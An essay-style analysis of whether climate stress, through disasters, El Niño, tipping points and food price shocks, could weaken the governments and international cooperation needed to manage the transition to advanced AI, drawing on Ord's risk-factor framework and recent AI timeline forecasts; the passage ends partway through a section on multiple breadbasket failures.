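# Climate stress as a risk factor for the transition to advanced AI

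## The claim and the idea of a risk factor

Global warming makes many kinds of extreme weather more frequent or more severe, which affects food prices, public budgets and relations between countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing quickly over the same years, and some researchers think that how governments handle it could decide the whole human future. The claim that climate stress is a risk factor for the transition to advanced AI means that disasters, food shocks, migration and tension between states could weaken the governments and international cooperation that people need to manage powerful AI, and so make a disastrous outcome from AI more likely.

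Climate stress is the burden that extreme weather and its effects place on a society, including weather caused by natural variation as well as long-term warming. A drought during El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, strains public finances whether or not greenhouse gases made the drought worse. The concern here is how extreme weather affects politics and, through politics, AI. This differs from the more familiar worry about the electricity that data centres use and the resulting emissions.

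### What managing the AI transition takes

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems match and then exceed people at most important work, and societies decide how to control these systems. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the related term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did. The worst feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This could happen if developers build systems whose goals conflict with human interests and then lose control of them, or if states use advanced AI against each other. Avoiding such a catastrophe seems to require competent regulators, agreements between rival states, public trust and money.

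Regulators matter because developers have commercial reasons to move faster than is safe. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts the AI risks found in earlier studies, lists governance failure as a risk in its own right. Policy procedures are slow while AI systems change fast, and companies know far more than officials about what their systems can do. To keep up with the technology and learn more of what companies know, an agency needs skilled staff and the attention of ministers, and a long run of emergencies could take up both.

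One careful government cannot manage the transition to advanced AI safely if its rivals are careless. Racing, in which developers or states cut safety effort to reach more powerful AI first, is less tempting when each side can check that the others are holding back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) looks to environmental diplomacy for precedents. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, succeeded with clear scientific agreement, identifiable substitute technologies and financial help for developing countries. AI is a harder case than even climate change, because it develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must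 Get Right* (2024) treats the international order and domestic governance as separate problems. The separation is useful for climate stress, because a food crisis might bring down a government but leave diplomacy between great powers, such as the United States and China, largely unchanged.

The need for public trust is more of an inference. When a rule delays a useful AI product, everyone can see the delay but not the benefit, so people will accept the rule only if they believe the officials who explain it. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, similarly count trust in institutions among the conditions under which a world three degrees hotter could be entirely manageable.

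If AI systems take over paid work faster than people can find other jobs, governments will have to support incomes and pay for retraining, perhaps while revenue from taxes on wages falls. Flood defences and disaster relief draw on the same budgets. Climate damage can also shrink those budgets. *Climate change*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that when farmland becomes less productive, tax revenue falls and the people in power can do less.

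### Ord's definition

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without having to cause one by itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, add that a risk factor may also reduce people's ability to respond to a catastrophe, which suits the climate case well. Their example is a war between great powers, which might leave humanity's long-term prospects intact but still push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons, or towards spending more on inventing worse ones.

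Ord measures a factor by subtraction. Take the probability of an existential catastrophe over some period, such as a century, with the factor at its present level. Then take the probability with the factor at its minimum. The difference is what the factor contributes to total risk:

Contribution of F = P(catastrophe | F at its present level) − P(catastrophe | F at its minimum)

The vertical bar means "given that". For a risk factor that lies mostly in the future, "present level" has to mean the course the world is now on, including the chance that things turn out worse than expected.

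In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. He guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of that risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. The reduction would be one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. Asteroids, which could destroy humanity directly, pose far less than one percentage point of risk over the same period. Both figures are in the same units, so someone choosing between work on asteroids and work on peace can compare them. Ord considers this one of the method's advantages.

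Contributions calculated by this subtraction can overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and can happen only if a famine and an arms race coincide. Removing either one removes all ten percentage points, so their contributions sum to twenty points, twice the total risk. A large contribution from climate stress is therefore compatible with an equally large one from bad diplomacy.

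Ord asks what would change if someone altered the risk factor. Comparing badly hit countries with lightly hit ones does not answer this, because poor countries often suffer more from the same storm and also have weaker governments to begin with. The comparison would attribute to the weather weakness that was already there.

The minimum is the hardest term to pin down for climate stress. Ord imagined the coming century with climate change not an issue. No policy can deliver that world, since some warming has already happened, and even a planet without warming would have droughts and El Niño years. The gap between the present course and a world free of climate stress is thus larger than the gap between the present course and the best achievable one. The larger gap is the natural one to use when judging how dangerous climate stress is, and the smaller one when deciding what to do about it. The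 smaller gap also depends on which methods are used. Mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) acts slowly, while resilience (the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning, for example through grain reserves) can help against a natural drought as well as one that warming made worse.

Ord called the idea of a risk factor dangerous. Almost everything people already value, such as better education, affects total risk a little, and he feared that those who care about existential catastrophe would drift into general good works and neglect the specific dangers that few others study. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, added that people might use the concept to justify work they already wanted to do. Four people wrote *A critique of The Precipice* for an exercise that invited criticism of the book. They endorse the distinction between direct risks and risk factors but find no clear rule for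 combining it with Ord's other ways of ranking dangers. They also doubt the probabilities, because nobody gets feedback on forecasts of events that have never occurred. These doubts don't undermine the definition of a risk factor, but they do count against any precise figure for the contribution of climate stress.

### Direct risks, threat multipliers and hazards

A direct risk can cause the catastrophe by itself, as a large enough asteroid could. Climate change may be both a direct risk and a risk factor, and the two need separate estimates. 80,000 Hours, for example, guesses that the indirect danger is about a hundred times the direct one, though it considers both small. The claim about the AI transition concerns only the indirect danger, so someone can accept it and still be quite sure that warming will never make the Earth uninhabitable.

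Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he found it more plausible that the moderate, expected amount of climate change would strain governments and international institutions, slightly worsening the largest risks, than that two catastrophes would happen at once. If two independent disasters each have a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. The strain is likely, so his argument does not need to be multiplied by the small probability of an extreme climate. AI matters here because Ord ranks it among the largest risks. If some strain raised every risk by a fifth, a risk of 10 per cent would rise to 12 per cent, while a risk of one in a thousand would rise only to 1.2 in a thousand.

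Security analysts usually call climate change a threat multiplier, meaning something that worsens existing dangers. CNA, an American research organisation that works for the armed forces, popularised the phrase with a 2007 report. A threat multiplier need have no connection with existential catastrophe. Drought might increase the threat of banditry in a dry border region enough to justify military preparation, yet could have no effect on humanity's long-term prospects. A risk factor in Ord's sense must raise the probability of existential catastrophe, by an amount that can at least in principle be quantified. Evidence that climate change multiplies threats is therefore relevant to the AI transition only with a further argument linking those threats to AI.

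Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the damaging event, such as a failed monsoon. Exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm, which depends on factors such as food stocks and public debt. Beard and Kemp report that some scholars now add a fourth element, response, because the reaction to a danger can also do damage, as when a government abuses emergency powers. This division helps explain why the same drought can ruin one country and do little harm to its neighbour, which Ord's single number cannot explain. Beard and Kemp compare two worlds that both warm by three degrees. A world with high levels of cooperation, wealth equality and trust in institutions may cope well. The same warming could be catastrophic in a world with conflict between states, polarised societies and mass-produced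 autonomous weapons.

In these terms, climate stress has two roles in the argument about AI. A storm or a failed harvest is a hazard to the society it strikes. If it leaves that society's government exhausted, it also makes the society more vulnerable to a different hazard, the arrival of powerful AI. Most research on climate and politics concerns the damage from the first hazard. The argument holds only if that damage is still present when powerful AI arrives, either because it lasts or because it happens around the same time.

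Beard and Kemp also think the common question "is climate change an existential risk?" is a bad one, because risk is a matter of likelihood, not yes or no, and climate change affects different populations in different ways. They would rather ask how much climate change adds to the overall level of risk under a given scenario. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues began from a similar complaint, that people often call climate change an imminent threat to humanity but nobody has a way to verify it. They set out to build a framework that includes indirect and systemic effects. Beard and Kemp dislike Ord's definition of existential risk, which they find vague about what "potential" means, but like him they ask how much difference climate change makes to the risk.

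### Who has made the argument

Few people have connected climate stress with AI in particular, and most have done so only briefly. An early example is Ord, who in 2020 described climate change as a stressor on national and international relations. Much of what he had in mind was the effort that goes into fighting it. Without climate change, committed people could work on other problems, and governments could direct their limited willingness to cooperate elsewhere. This mechanism differs from the effects of a flood or a famine because it would operate even in a century of mild weather, as long as climate negotiations kept taking up diplomats' time. Ord called his reasoning a sketch and said he would like to see others argue it properly.

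McAleese comes closest to making the full claim. His report is about whether humanity would be safer if superintelligent AI arrived sooner or later, and he includes climate change among the other factors that could alter the answer. Over the next several decades, he writes, it might increase tension over resources such as water, or encourage the reckless development of new technologies. Worse relations between states would make agreements against arms races harder to reach. He also suggests that a population suffering from severe climate change might be desperate enough to try anything, in which case nobody would listen to advice to go slowly with AI. These are conjectures, and McAleese offers no evidence for them beyond their plausibility. Even so, he lists avoiding climate change among the actions that are probably beneficial across a wide range of futures.

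Writers on internet forums about AI risk have also compared forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, with the earliest dates for climate tipping points. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. The comparison suggests that AGI will probably come first, but climate change could still cause trouble if AGI arrives late, if a tipping point arrives early, or if ordinary disasters absorb policymakers' attention in the meantime.

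80,000 Hours lists AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the threats that climate change could worsen. It argues in general terms that the most promising ways of reducing global risks often depend on cooperation, which climate change seems likely to make harder. It also argues that rapid progress in AI could make this century unusually important, and that climate change will add more unpredictable events to it. But the detailed parts of the profile deal with migration, war and unrest, and the profile does not trace a path from any of these to a specific failure in the control of AI. 80,000 Hours calls its reasoning about larger wars "pretty speculative".

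### The five premises

The argument becomes easier to examine as a chain of five premises:

1. Serious climate stress falls within the AI transition.
2. It weakens institutions and cooperation.
3. It weakens the institutions and the kinds of cooperation that matter for AI.
4. The net result is more danger from AI.
5. The effect is large enough, and open enough to influence, to affect what people should do.

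The first premise rests on a distinction between state risks and step risks, which McAleese takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. A step risk is concentrated around a single event, and McAleese counts the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk. If he is right, a drought some years before that event could affect its outcome, by wrecking a treaty or bringing to power a government whose actions its successors cannot undo, but a drought thirty years afterwards could not, however severe.

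The third premise does not follow from the second. 80,000 Hours expects much of the conflict from climate change to be civil conflict in places that are already unstable and particularly vulnerable. But a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Unless the damage reaches those countries, directly or through trade, migration and alliances, the third premise could be false even if the second is true of half the world.

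The fourth premise is that the harmful effects of climate stress outweigh the helpful ones. A poorer and more distracted world might regulate AI badly, but it might also build AI more slowly, and a shared disaster sometimes makes rivals more willing to talk.

The fifth can fail even when the other four hold. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate change makes other existential threats worse, but still advises most readers who share its priorities to work on those threats directly, because they are larger and receive less attention. Overturning that advice would require showing either that climate stress adds more to those threats than the organisation supposes or that some way of reducing it is unusually cheap.

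Long chains of premises like this one deserve suspicion. Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer in the conversation with Ord, wondered whether people find stories in which several things go wrong more believable as details are added, though each detail can only make the story less probable. If the first four premises each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. This calculation is somewhat too harsh on the argument, because most of the premises are matters of degree and because climate stress can affect governments by several routes, so one may hold where another fails. But it does show why evidence for one premise is not enough to establish the others. For example, a study that finds more riots in dry years supports the second premise but not the third. Each premise therefore needs to be tested separately, in the order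 of the chain.

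## How much climate stress falls within the AI transition

Whether serious climate stress falls within the AI transition depends on when the transition happens and on the weather in those years. In late 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier. Long-term warming is slow, at roughly 0.3°C a decade, but natural swings on top of it can be abrupt. 2026 is ending with the strongest El Niño since modern records began.

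### When the decisive years might come

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks models' "time horizons", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months, around autumn 2028. An extrapolation this long deserves little weight as a forecast, particularly because METR's tasks are mostly software, but it shows how little time the present trend leaves.

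The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, bases its forecasts mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasts probably share evidence, since AI forecasters all look at the same few laboratories and many of the same tests, so their agreement is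 weaker evidence than it seems.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. If so, the decisive years could stretch through the 2030s or later, even if the AI Futures Project is right about what the systems can do in 2027.

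Until recently, forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus varied widely on when a demanding form of AGI would arrive. The system would have to pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car with robotic limbs. The median date was 2033, with a quarter of the probability before 2028 and another quarter after 2045. The years 2028, 2035 and 2050 are therefore reasonable test dates for the decisive part of the transition, when developers and governments settle who controls the most powerful systems and how. The evidence from late 2026 favours the earlier dates.

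### Present warming and the delay before emission cuts show

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), an annual update of the main climate measurements, puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C above the average for 1850 to 1900. This warming was rising by 0.27°C a decade (range 0.2 to 0.4°C). Observed warming averaged 1.26°C over the ten years to 2025, and people had caused 1.24°C of it, so natural variation almost cancelled out over the decade, though it can dominate a single month or year.

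Other estimates of the rate are close to this one or somewhat higher. Zeke Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, fits a curve to temperatures since 1970 and finds a long-term level of 1.48°C, now rising by 0.34°C a decade, about twice the rate between 1970 and 2000. The average rate over the past thirty years is lower, at 0.28°C a decade. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, a February 2026 commentary by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, estimates 0.31°C a decade. Part of the acceleration comes from cleaner air, because particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and had been masking some of the warming.

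Cutting emissions does not lower the temperature quickly, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere and even reduced emissions add to it. In *Climate Change 2021*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, compared scenarios with low and high emissions. It found that differences in the temperature trend would begin to emerge from natural variation within about twenty years. The effect of cuts that began in 2027 might therefore become visible in the global temperature record in the 2040s. The cuts would do some good from the start, but for a long time the benefit would be smaller than the natural variation.

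The IPCC's scenarios show the same delay, with emissions policy making little difference to temperatures over the next decade but a large difference by the middle of the century. For 2021 to 2040, the IPCC's best estimates of average warming range from 1.5°C with very low emissions to 1.6°C with very high emissions. For 2041 to 2060, they range from 1.6°C to 2.4°C.

### Warming by 2028, 2035 and 2050

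A rough calculation shows how much of the coming warming is still open to influence at each of the three dates. Multiplying Hausfather's two rates, 0.28°C and 0.34°C a decade, by the time from 2026 gives the added warming if present trends continue. For the effect of mitigation, suppose that emissions fall in a straight line from their present level to zero in 2050, and that each year's warming shrinks in proportion to that year's emissions. This would be a far faster decline than anything the world has achieved. The warming prevented after T years is then:

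Prevented warming = r × T² ÷ 48

Here r is the present annual rate of warming, and 48 is twice the number of years from 2026 to 2050. The benefit is tiny at first and then grows quickly because time is squared.

| Decisive years around | Added warming at present rates | Amount that the cuts would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.06–0.07°C | less than 0.01°C |
| 2035 | 0.25–0.31°C | about 0.05°C |
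| 2050 | 0.67–0.82°C | 0.34–0.41°C |

If the decisive years of the AI transition come around 2028, climate policy can do almost nothing about how warm the world will be then. All but a few hundredths of a degree of that year's roughly 1.5°C of long-term warming has already happened. By 2035 long-term warming would be between 1.7°C and 1.8°C, and even drastic emissions cuts would prevent less than a fifth of the further warming from today. By 2050 the world would be well past 2°C on present trends, with about half of the further warming still depending on what people do.

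Several things could shift these numbers. Deep cuts in methane would bring a larger early benefit because it breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide. But burning less coal also removes reflective particles from the air. Ripple and colleagues estimate that such particles hide up to about 0.5°C of warming, so a rapid clean-up could cancel much of the gain by 2035. The figure for 2050 agrees reasonably well with the IPCC's scenarios. Ripple and colleagues say present policies and pledges may resemble the IPCC's middle path, where warming averages 2.0°C for 2041 to 2060, against 1.6°C on the lowest path. But the lowest path assumed that emissions would start falling steeply in the early 2020s, and emissions from energy instead reached a record in 2024, so some of that 0.4°C difference can probably no longer be avoided.

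The table covers only future warming, whereas Ord's subtraction also counts the warming that has already happened. A small number in the first row therefore means that the climate in 2028 will be very close to today's, which already brings severe weather, not that climate stress will be small.

### The record El Niño of 2026 and 2027

El Niño begins when the trade winds weaken and warm surface water spreads eastward across the tropical Pacific. The ocean then releases stored heat into the air, and rainfall shifts across much of the world. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, calls the present event the strongest since modern records began in 1950. It forecasts that surface temperatures in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific will average 3.6°C above normal from December to February (Dixon, *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño*,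 2026). The previous very strong event, in 2015 and 2016, peaked at 2.6°C above normal (Global Issues, *Strongest El Niño on record pushes temperatures into uncharted territory, UN warns*, 2026). The WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* forecasts a peak in December or January. It rates El Niño as nearly certain to last through March 2027 and puts the chance of El Niño from March to May at 80 per cent.

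The effect on global temperature was already large in November, which was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850 to 1900 average, according to preliminary data from the European climate service Copernicus (The Korea Herald, *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November*, 2026). It was the first month above 2°C in a record that starts in 1940. Many climate models had not projected such warmth for another seven or eight years (PBS News, *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal*, 2026). One month above 2°C does not breach the Paris Agreement, whose limits concern warming over decades. Datasets can differ by up to 0.1°C, so some may put November slightly below 2°C.

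Hausfather's trend can be used to separate long-term warming from El Niño, at least for temperature. The long-term level accounted for about 1.48°C of November's warmth, and a little under 0.6°C lay above it. Earlier big El Niños peaked between 0.35°C and 0.45°C above the trend of their time, so this spike was larger, but not hugely so. The main change is in the long-term level, which was about 1.14°C in early 2016. The same spike then would have taken a month to only about 1.7°C. Warming therefore explains most of the difference between November 2026 and the nineteenth century, while El Niño explains most of the difference between November 2026 and an ordinary month of the 2020s.

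Even the natural part is partly linked to warming. In Trapnell's *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest years on record* (2026), the WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, explains that El Niño releases heat from the ocean rather than adding new heat to the planet. The ocean is now the warmest ever measured, so there is more heat to release.

Background warming also makes it harder to compare El Niños with one another. The American government's Climate Prediction Center subtracts the average temperature change across the tropical oceans, so that general warming isn't mistaken for a stronger El Niño. The Center's November 2026 update, *ENSO*, put this index at 2.0°C for August to October. A record would take at least 2.5°C over three months, and the Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 83 per cent chance of reaching that level in October to December. Hausfather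 (2026) notes in *'Super El Niño' reaches 'remarkable' all-time record* that the subtraction can understate the strongest events, which warm the tropics well beyond the patch of ocean that defines them. The present event is the strongest since 1950 by the WMO's measure, but was not yet the strongest by the Center's.

These figures don't measure how much of the damage warming caused, so dividing 1.48 by 2.05 doesn't show that warming caused 72 per cent of the stress. El Niño does much of its harm by shifting rainfall, which brings drought to some regions and floods to others and can ruin harvests. It did this long before people changed the climate. Warming makes the heat worse, dries soils faster and allows heavier downpours. How much El Niño and warming each contribute varies from place to place. An estimate of what warming adds to the danger from AI should therefore include only part of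 the stress from this El Niño.

The timing of the stress matters more here than its cause. Global temperature tends to lag behind changes in the tropical Pacific by about three months, and Hausfather thinks 2027 will almost certainly be the warmest year on record. Global Issues reported that Kamal Kishore, the United Nations' representative for disaster risk reduction, said the response has to continue until at least the end of 2027. That period covers the whole year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to become able to replace the best AI researchers. The overlap is a coincidence. The very strong El Niños before this one began in 1982, 1997 and 2015, so a transition of two or three years would often have missed them all, while one lasting ten or fifteen years would have a good chance of including at least one.

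El Niño is also among the more predictable kinds of climate stress. Scientists forecast this one as early as April, which gave governments months to prepare, and Zimbabwe approved a drought plan in September. A sudden heatwave or flood gives far less warning. A government trying to keep officials free for other work can manage a predictable burden more easily than an equally large surprise.

### Tipping points and how long they take

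The worst damage from a climate tipping point can come centuries after the climate crosses it, which matters because people often look to tipping points for a shock large enough to upset the whole world. Ripple and colleagues list sixteen major parts of the climate system that could tip, and think that tipping may already be under way, or could start soon, for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and parts of the Amazon. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated both the thresholds and the time each change takes in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). These times differ so much that the order in which the systems tip is a poor guide to the order in which they would hurt people.

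The ice sheets could be the first to cross their tipping points. Ripple and colleagues put Greenland's threshold between 0.8°C and 3.4°C of warming, so it could tip well before 2050 and may have done so already. The ice loss would be extremely slow. Armstrong McKay and colleagues give a central estimate of 10,000 years for Greenland (minimum 1,000) and 2,000 years for West Antarctica (minimum 500). Passing these thresholds in the 2030s could commit coastal cities to centuries of rising seas, but it would add little to the difficulties of a government dealing with AI in the same decade.

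The Amazon forest produces some of its own rain, because water that its trees release falls again downwind. Clearing, fire and drought interrupt this cycle, and beyond some point the forest could keep drying without further clearing until large parts became savanna. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that this dieback would take about a century, and at least fifty years. If the AI transition is long, the early stages of dieback could still hurt South America during it. Brazil gets around half of its electricity from hydropower, which depends on rain, and its farms supply much of the world's soy.

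The tipping point that could matter most is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep Europe mild. Some of the earliest estimates for the start of a collapse fall around 2037. These estimates are speculative. Armstrong McKay and colleagues' central estimate for the threshold is 4°C of warming, far above the present level, though their range begins at 1.4°C. They expect a collapse to take about fifty years but consider fifteen possible. At that fastest rate, a collapse that started in 2037 would be complete by about 2052. European governments would have spent those fifteen years adapting farms, homes and energy supplies to a much colder climate, with little attention left for anything else.

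The systems can also destabilise each other. In one chain that Ripple and colleagues describe, meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, the tropical rain belts shift, and the northern Amazon dries. They cite modelling in which even a temporary overshoot of the temperature limits raises the risk of tipping by up to 72 per cent. This is a reason for more caution about the long run, but it does not speed up the slow stages of the chain.

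People could also cause an abrupt change. If warming alarmed governments enough, one of them might cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. If the programme ran for thirty years while greenhouse gases kept building up, and then stopped, the warming it had masked would return within a few years. Stopping after two years would cause almost no rebound. The worst rebound would therefore be decades away, although a dispute over whether to start such a programme could come much sooner.

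Tipping points hardly matter for an AI transition centred on 2028, and they are a minor concern for one centred on 2035. Around 2050, a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) becomes a serious but uncertain possibility. If the early AI forecasts are right, the case for climate stress as a risk factor has to rest on ordinary extremes such as heat, drought and floods.

### Could AI arrive before warming matters?

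Someone who expects superhuman AI by about 2028 could object that the important decisions about AI will be made long before the climate becomes dangerous in the 2040s. The world will warm by less than a tenth of a degree before then, roughly an eighth of the warming that El Niño added in November 2026. On this view, if people lose control of superhuman AI, they will have much worse problems than the climate, and if they keep control, they may be able to use it to speed up clean energy and help countries adapt.

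The calculation supports the objection about future warming, but it does not show that there is little climate stress now. Jeong Jong-o (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24 on the WMO's latest account of the climate, gives a preliminary estimate of more than 30,000 excess deaths from heat, drought and wildfire in Europe in 2026. A heatwave in April exposed about 146.5 million people in India to extreme temperatures. In late August, a glacier collapsed in the Himalayas and caused floods that killed more than 1,300 people. These disasters came before El Niño reached its full strength. The WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) uses data only up to September, so it leaves out the latest effects. According to Trapnell, the World Health Organization has since classified the expected health effects of extreme heat and El Niño as a health emergency for the first time.

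Shocks on this scale show that serious climate stress exists in the years when AI may become decisive, but they are much weaker evidence that the stress will affect AI. A disaster can kill many people without making a government worse at regulating technology companies. Some of the disasters would also have happened, perhaps less severely, without warming.

The objection also depends on AI arriving on a single date. A laboratory might automate its research in 2027, and states might then spend another ten years arguing about treaties, military uses and who gets the income. Such a long transition is more likely if organisations set the pace, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect. Ten more years would add about 0.3°C of warming at present rates and would probably include at least one further El Niño, though not necessarily a very strong one. How much this matters depends on whether the early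 decisions can be reversed. If superintelligent AI is a step risk, as McAleese thinks, most of the danger could pass in the first year or two, before the extra warming occurs.

A deliberate slowdown of AI would lengthen the period too. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 applies only if there is no slowdown. Delaying the decisive years from 2028 to 2035 would mean about 0.2°C of additional warming and seven more years of floods, heatwaves and failed rains. This seems a small drawback if the time goes into making AI safe, and it is hardly a reason to rush. But people who want to slow AI down have more reason than others to care what the climate will be like in the 2030s.

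Earlier damage might also last into the transition. A government that borrows to rebuild after a flood carries the debt for years, and voters who feel abandoned in a disaster may distrust officials for just as long. If the political damage from a shock halved every five years, a quarter of it would remain after ten, so a drought in 2018 could still be weakening a state in 2028. If it halved every six months, almost nothing would remain after three years, and only shocks very close to the decisive years would count. The relevance of past climate stress therefore depends heavily on how quickly states recover, and slow recovery is plausible but not shown by these examples. The case for counting the present El Niño depends least on the recovery rate. Its effects will run through 2027, so even if recovery were fairly quick, some governments would still be dealing with them in 2028.

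## Food shocks, export bans and unrest

A drought in one country can raise the price of bread in another that had enough rain. Food is therefore one of the main ways climate stress could weaken governments far from the original disaster. Research on this route is relevant to the second premise, that climate stress damages institutions and cooperation. Most of this research is about protests and riots.

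### How a failed harvest becomes a world price shock

Most countries consume most of the grain they grow, so the world market is small compared with the world harvest, and a handful of exporters supply it. When drought ruins the crop in one of them, its customers turn to the others. People buy only slightly less staple food when prices rise, so prices have to rise a lot before demand matches the smaller supply.

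Stocks normally limit price rises, because traders and governments store grain in good years and sell it in bad ones. But once stocks approach the minimum that mills and shops need to keep running, nobody has a surplus to sell, and the same shortfall raises prices much more. Importers who expect this buy early and in bulk, which adds to demand when stocks are already low. Exporters that fear shortages at home tax or ban exports. Importers also cut tariffs on food to protect their consumers, which keeps consumption up while supply is short.

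Martin and Anderson (2011) explain in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* why export bans and import tariff cuts cancel each other out. An export ban holds the domestic price down by keeping grain at home, but it takes that grain off the world market. If importers then cut tariffs by the same amount, domestic prices everywhere end up where they would have been without the measures, and only the world price is higher. They compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, which improves nobody's view and worsens the view of anyone who stays seated.

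Their model becomes very simple if farmers can't grow more within the year, stocks are too low to help and every country reacts in the same way:

Rise in world price = shortfall in supply ÷ (sensitivity of demand × share of the price rise that reaches consumers)

Suppose supply falls 2 per cent short, and demand drops by 1 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in the price consumers pay. If the whole rise in the world price reaches consumers, the world price goes up by 20 per cent. If governments let only half of it through, the world price has to rise by 40 per cent, and consumers still pay 20 per cent more. Earlier studies found that about half of the rise was passed through for rice and wheat.

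### The crisis of 2007 and 2008

Wheat followed the usual pattern fairly closely. Drought cut Australia's harvests in 2006 and 2007, when world stocks were already low and expensive oil and demand for biofuels were pushing up grain prices. Rice was less typical because the world harvest had not failed. India restricted rice exports in late 2007 to protect its own consumers, Vietnam and others followed, and the Philippines, a large importer, bought heavily at rising prices. The price of Thai rice, the usual benchmark, roughly tripled within months. It began to fall in May 2008, around the time Japan signalled it might release rice from its reserves.

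Martin and Anderson estimated how much of the rise in the world rice price between 2005 and 2008 came from trade policy. They measured how much each country's domestic price changed relative to the world price, then averaged the changes, weighting countries by their consumption. Domestic prices fell by 46 per cent relative to world prices, which they treat as having pushed the world price up by 46 per cent. The world price rose by 127 per cent, so other causes must have raised it by about a further 55 per cent (1.46 × 1.55 ≈ 2.27).

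| 2005 to 2008 | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in world price | 127% | 114% |
| Push from trade measures | 46% | 28% |
| Push from everything else | about 55% | about 67% |
| Share due to trade measures | about 45% | about 29% |

These shares include the effect of importers' tariff cuts as well as export bans. The method also counts any lag between world and domestic prices as government policy, though some of the lag could come from slow transport or long contracts. The price data for developing countries in those years were weaker than for earlier years, and the calculation assumes that demand is equally sensitive everywhere. "Nearly half" for rice is therefore a rough estimate, but trade policy would still matter unless the error were very large.

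The same thing had happened between 1972 and 1974, when domestic rice prices fell by 58 per cent relative to world prices. Rich countries shielded their consumers much less in 2008 than they had then. This helped the wheat market a little but made little difference to rice, because rich countries eat only about 3 per cent of the world's rice. Governments still have no effective agreement against restricting exports, because World Trade Organization rules barely limit such restrictions.

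The rice crisis complicates any estimate of how much climate change contributes to food shocks, because political decisions can turn a small shortage, or fear of one, into a severe shock. Bad weather may set this off, but the same weather would do far less harm if countries responded more cooperatively.

### When several harvests fail together

A harvest failure in one region is usually manageable because other regions have normal years. The danger is greater if several breadbaskets, the regions that grow much of the world's grain, fail at once. In *Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure under 1.5 and 2 °C global warming*, Gaupp, Hall and colleagues (2019) used simulated weather to estimate how often bad growing conditions would coincide in five major producing areas. Their method relied on copulas, statistical functions that describe how likely several things are to be extreme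 together. For maize, the risk of multiple failures rose from 6 per cent in the recent historical climate to 40 per cent with 1.5°C of warming and 54 per cent with 2°C.

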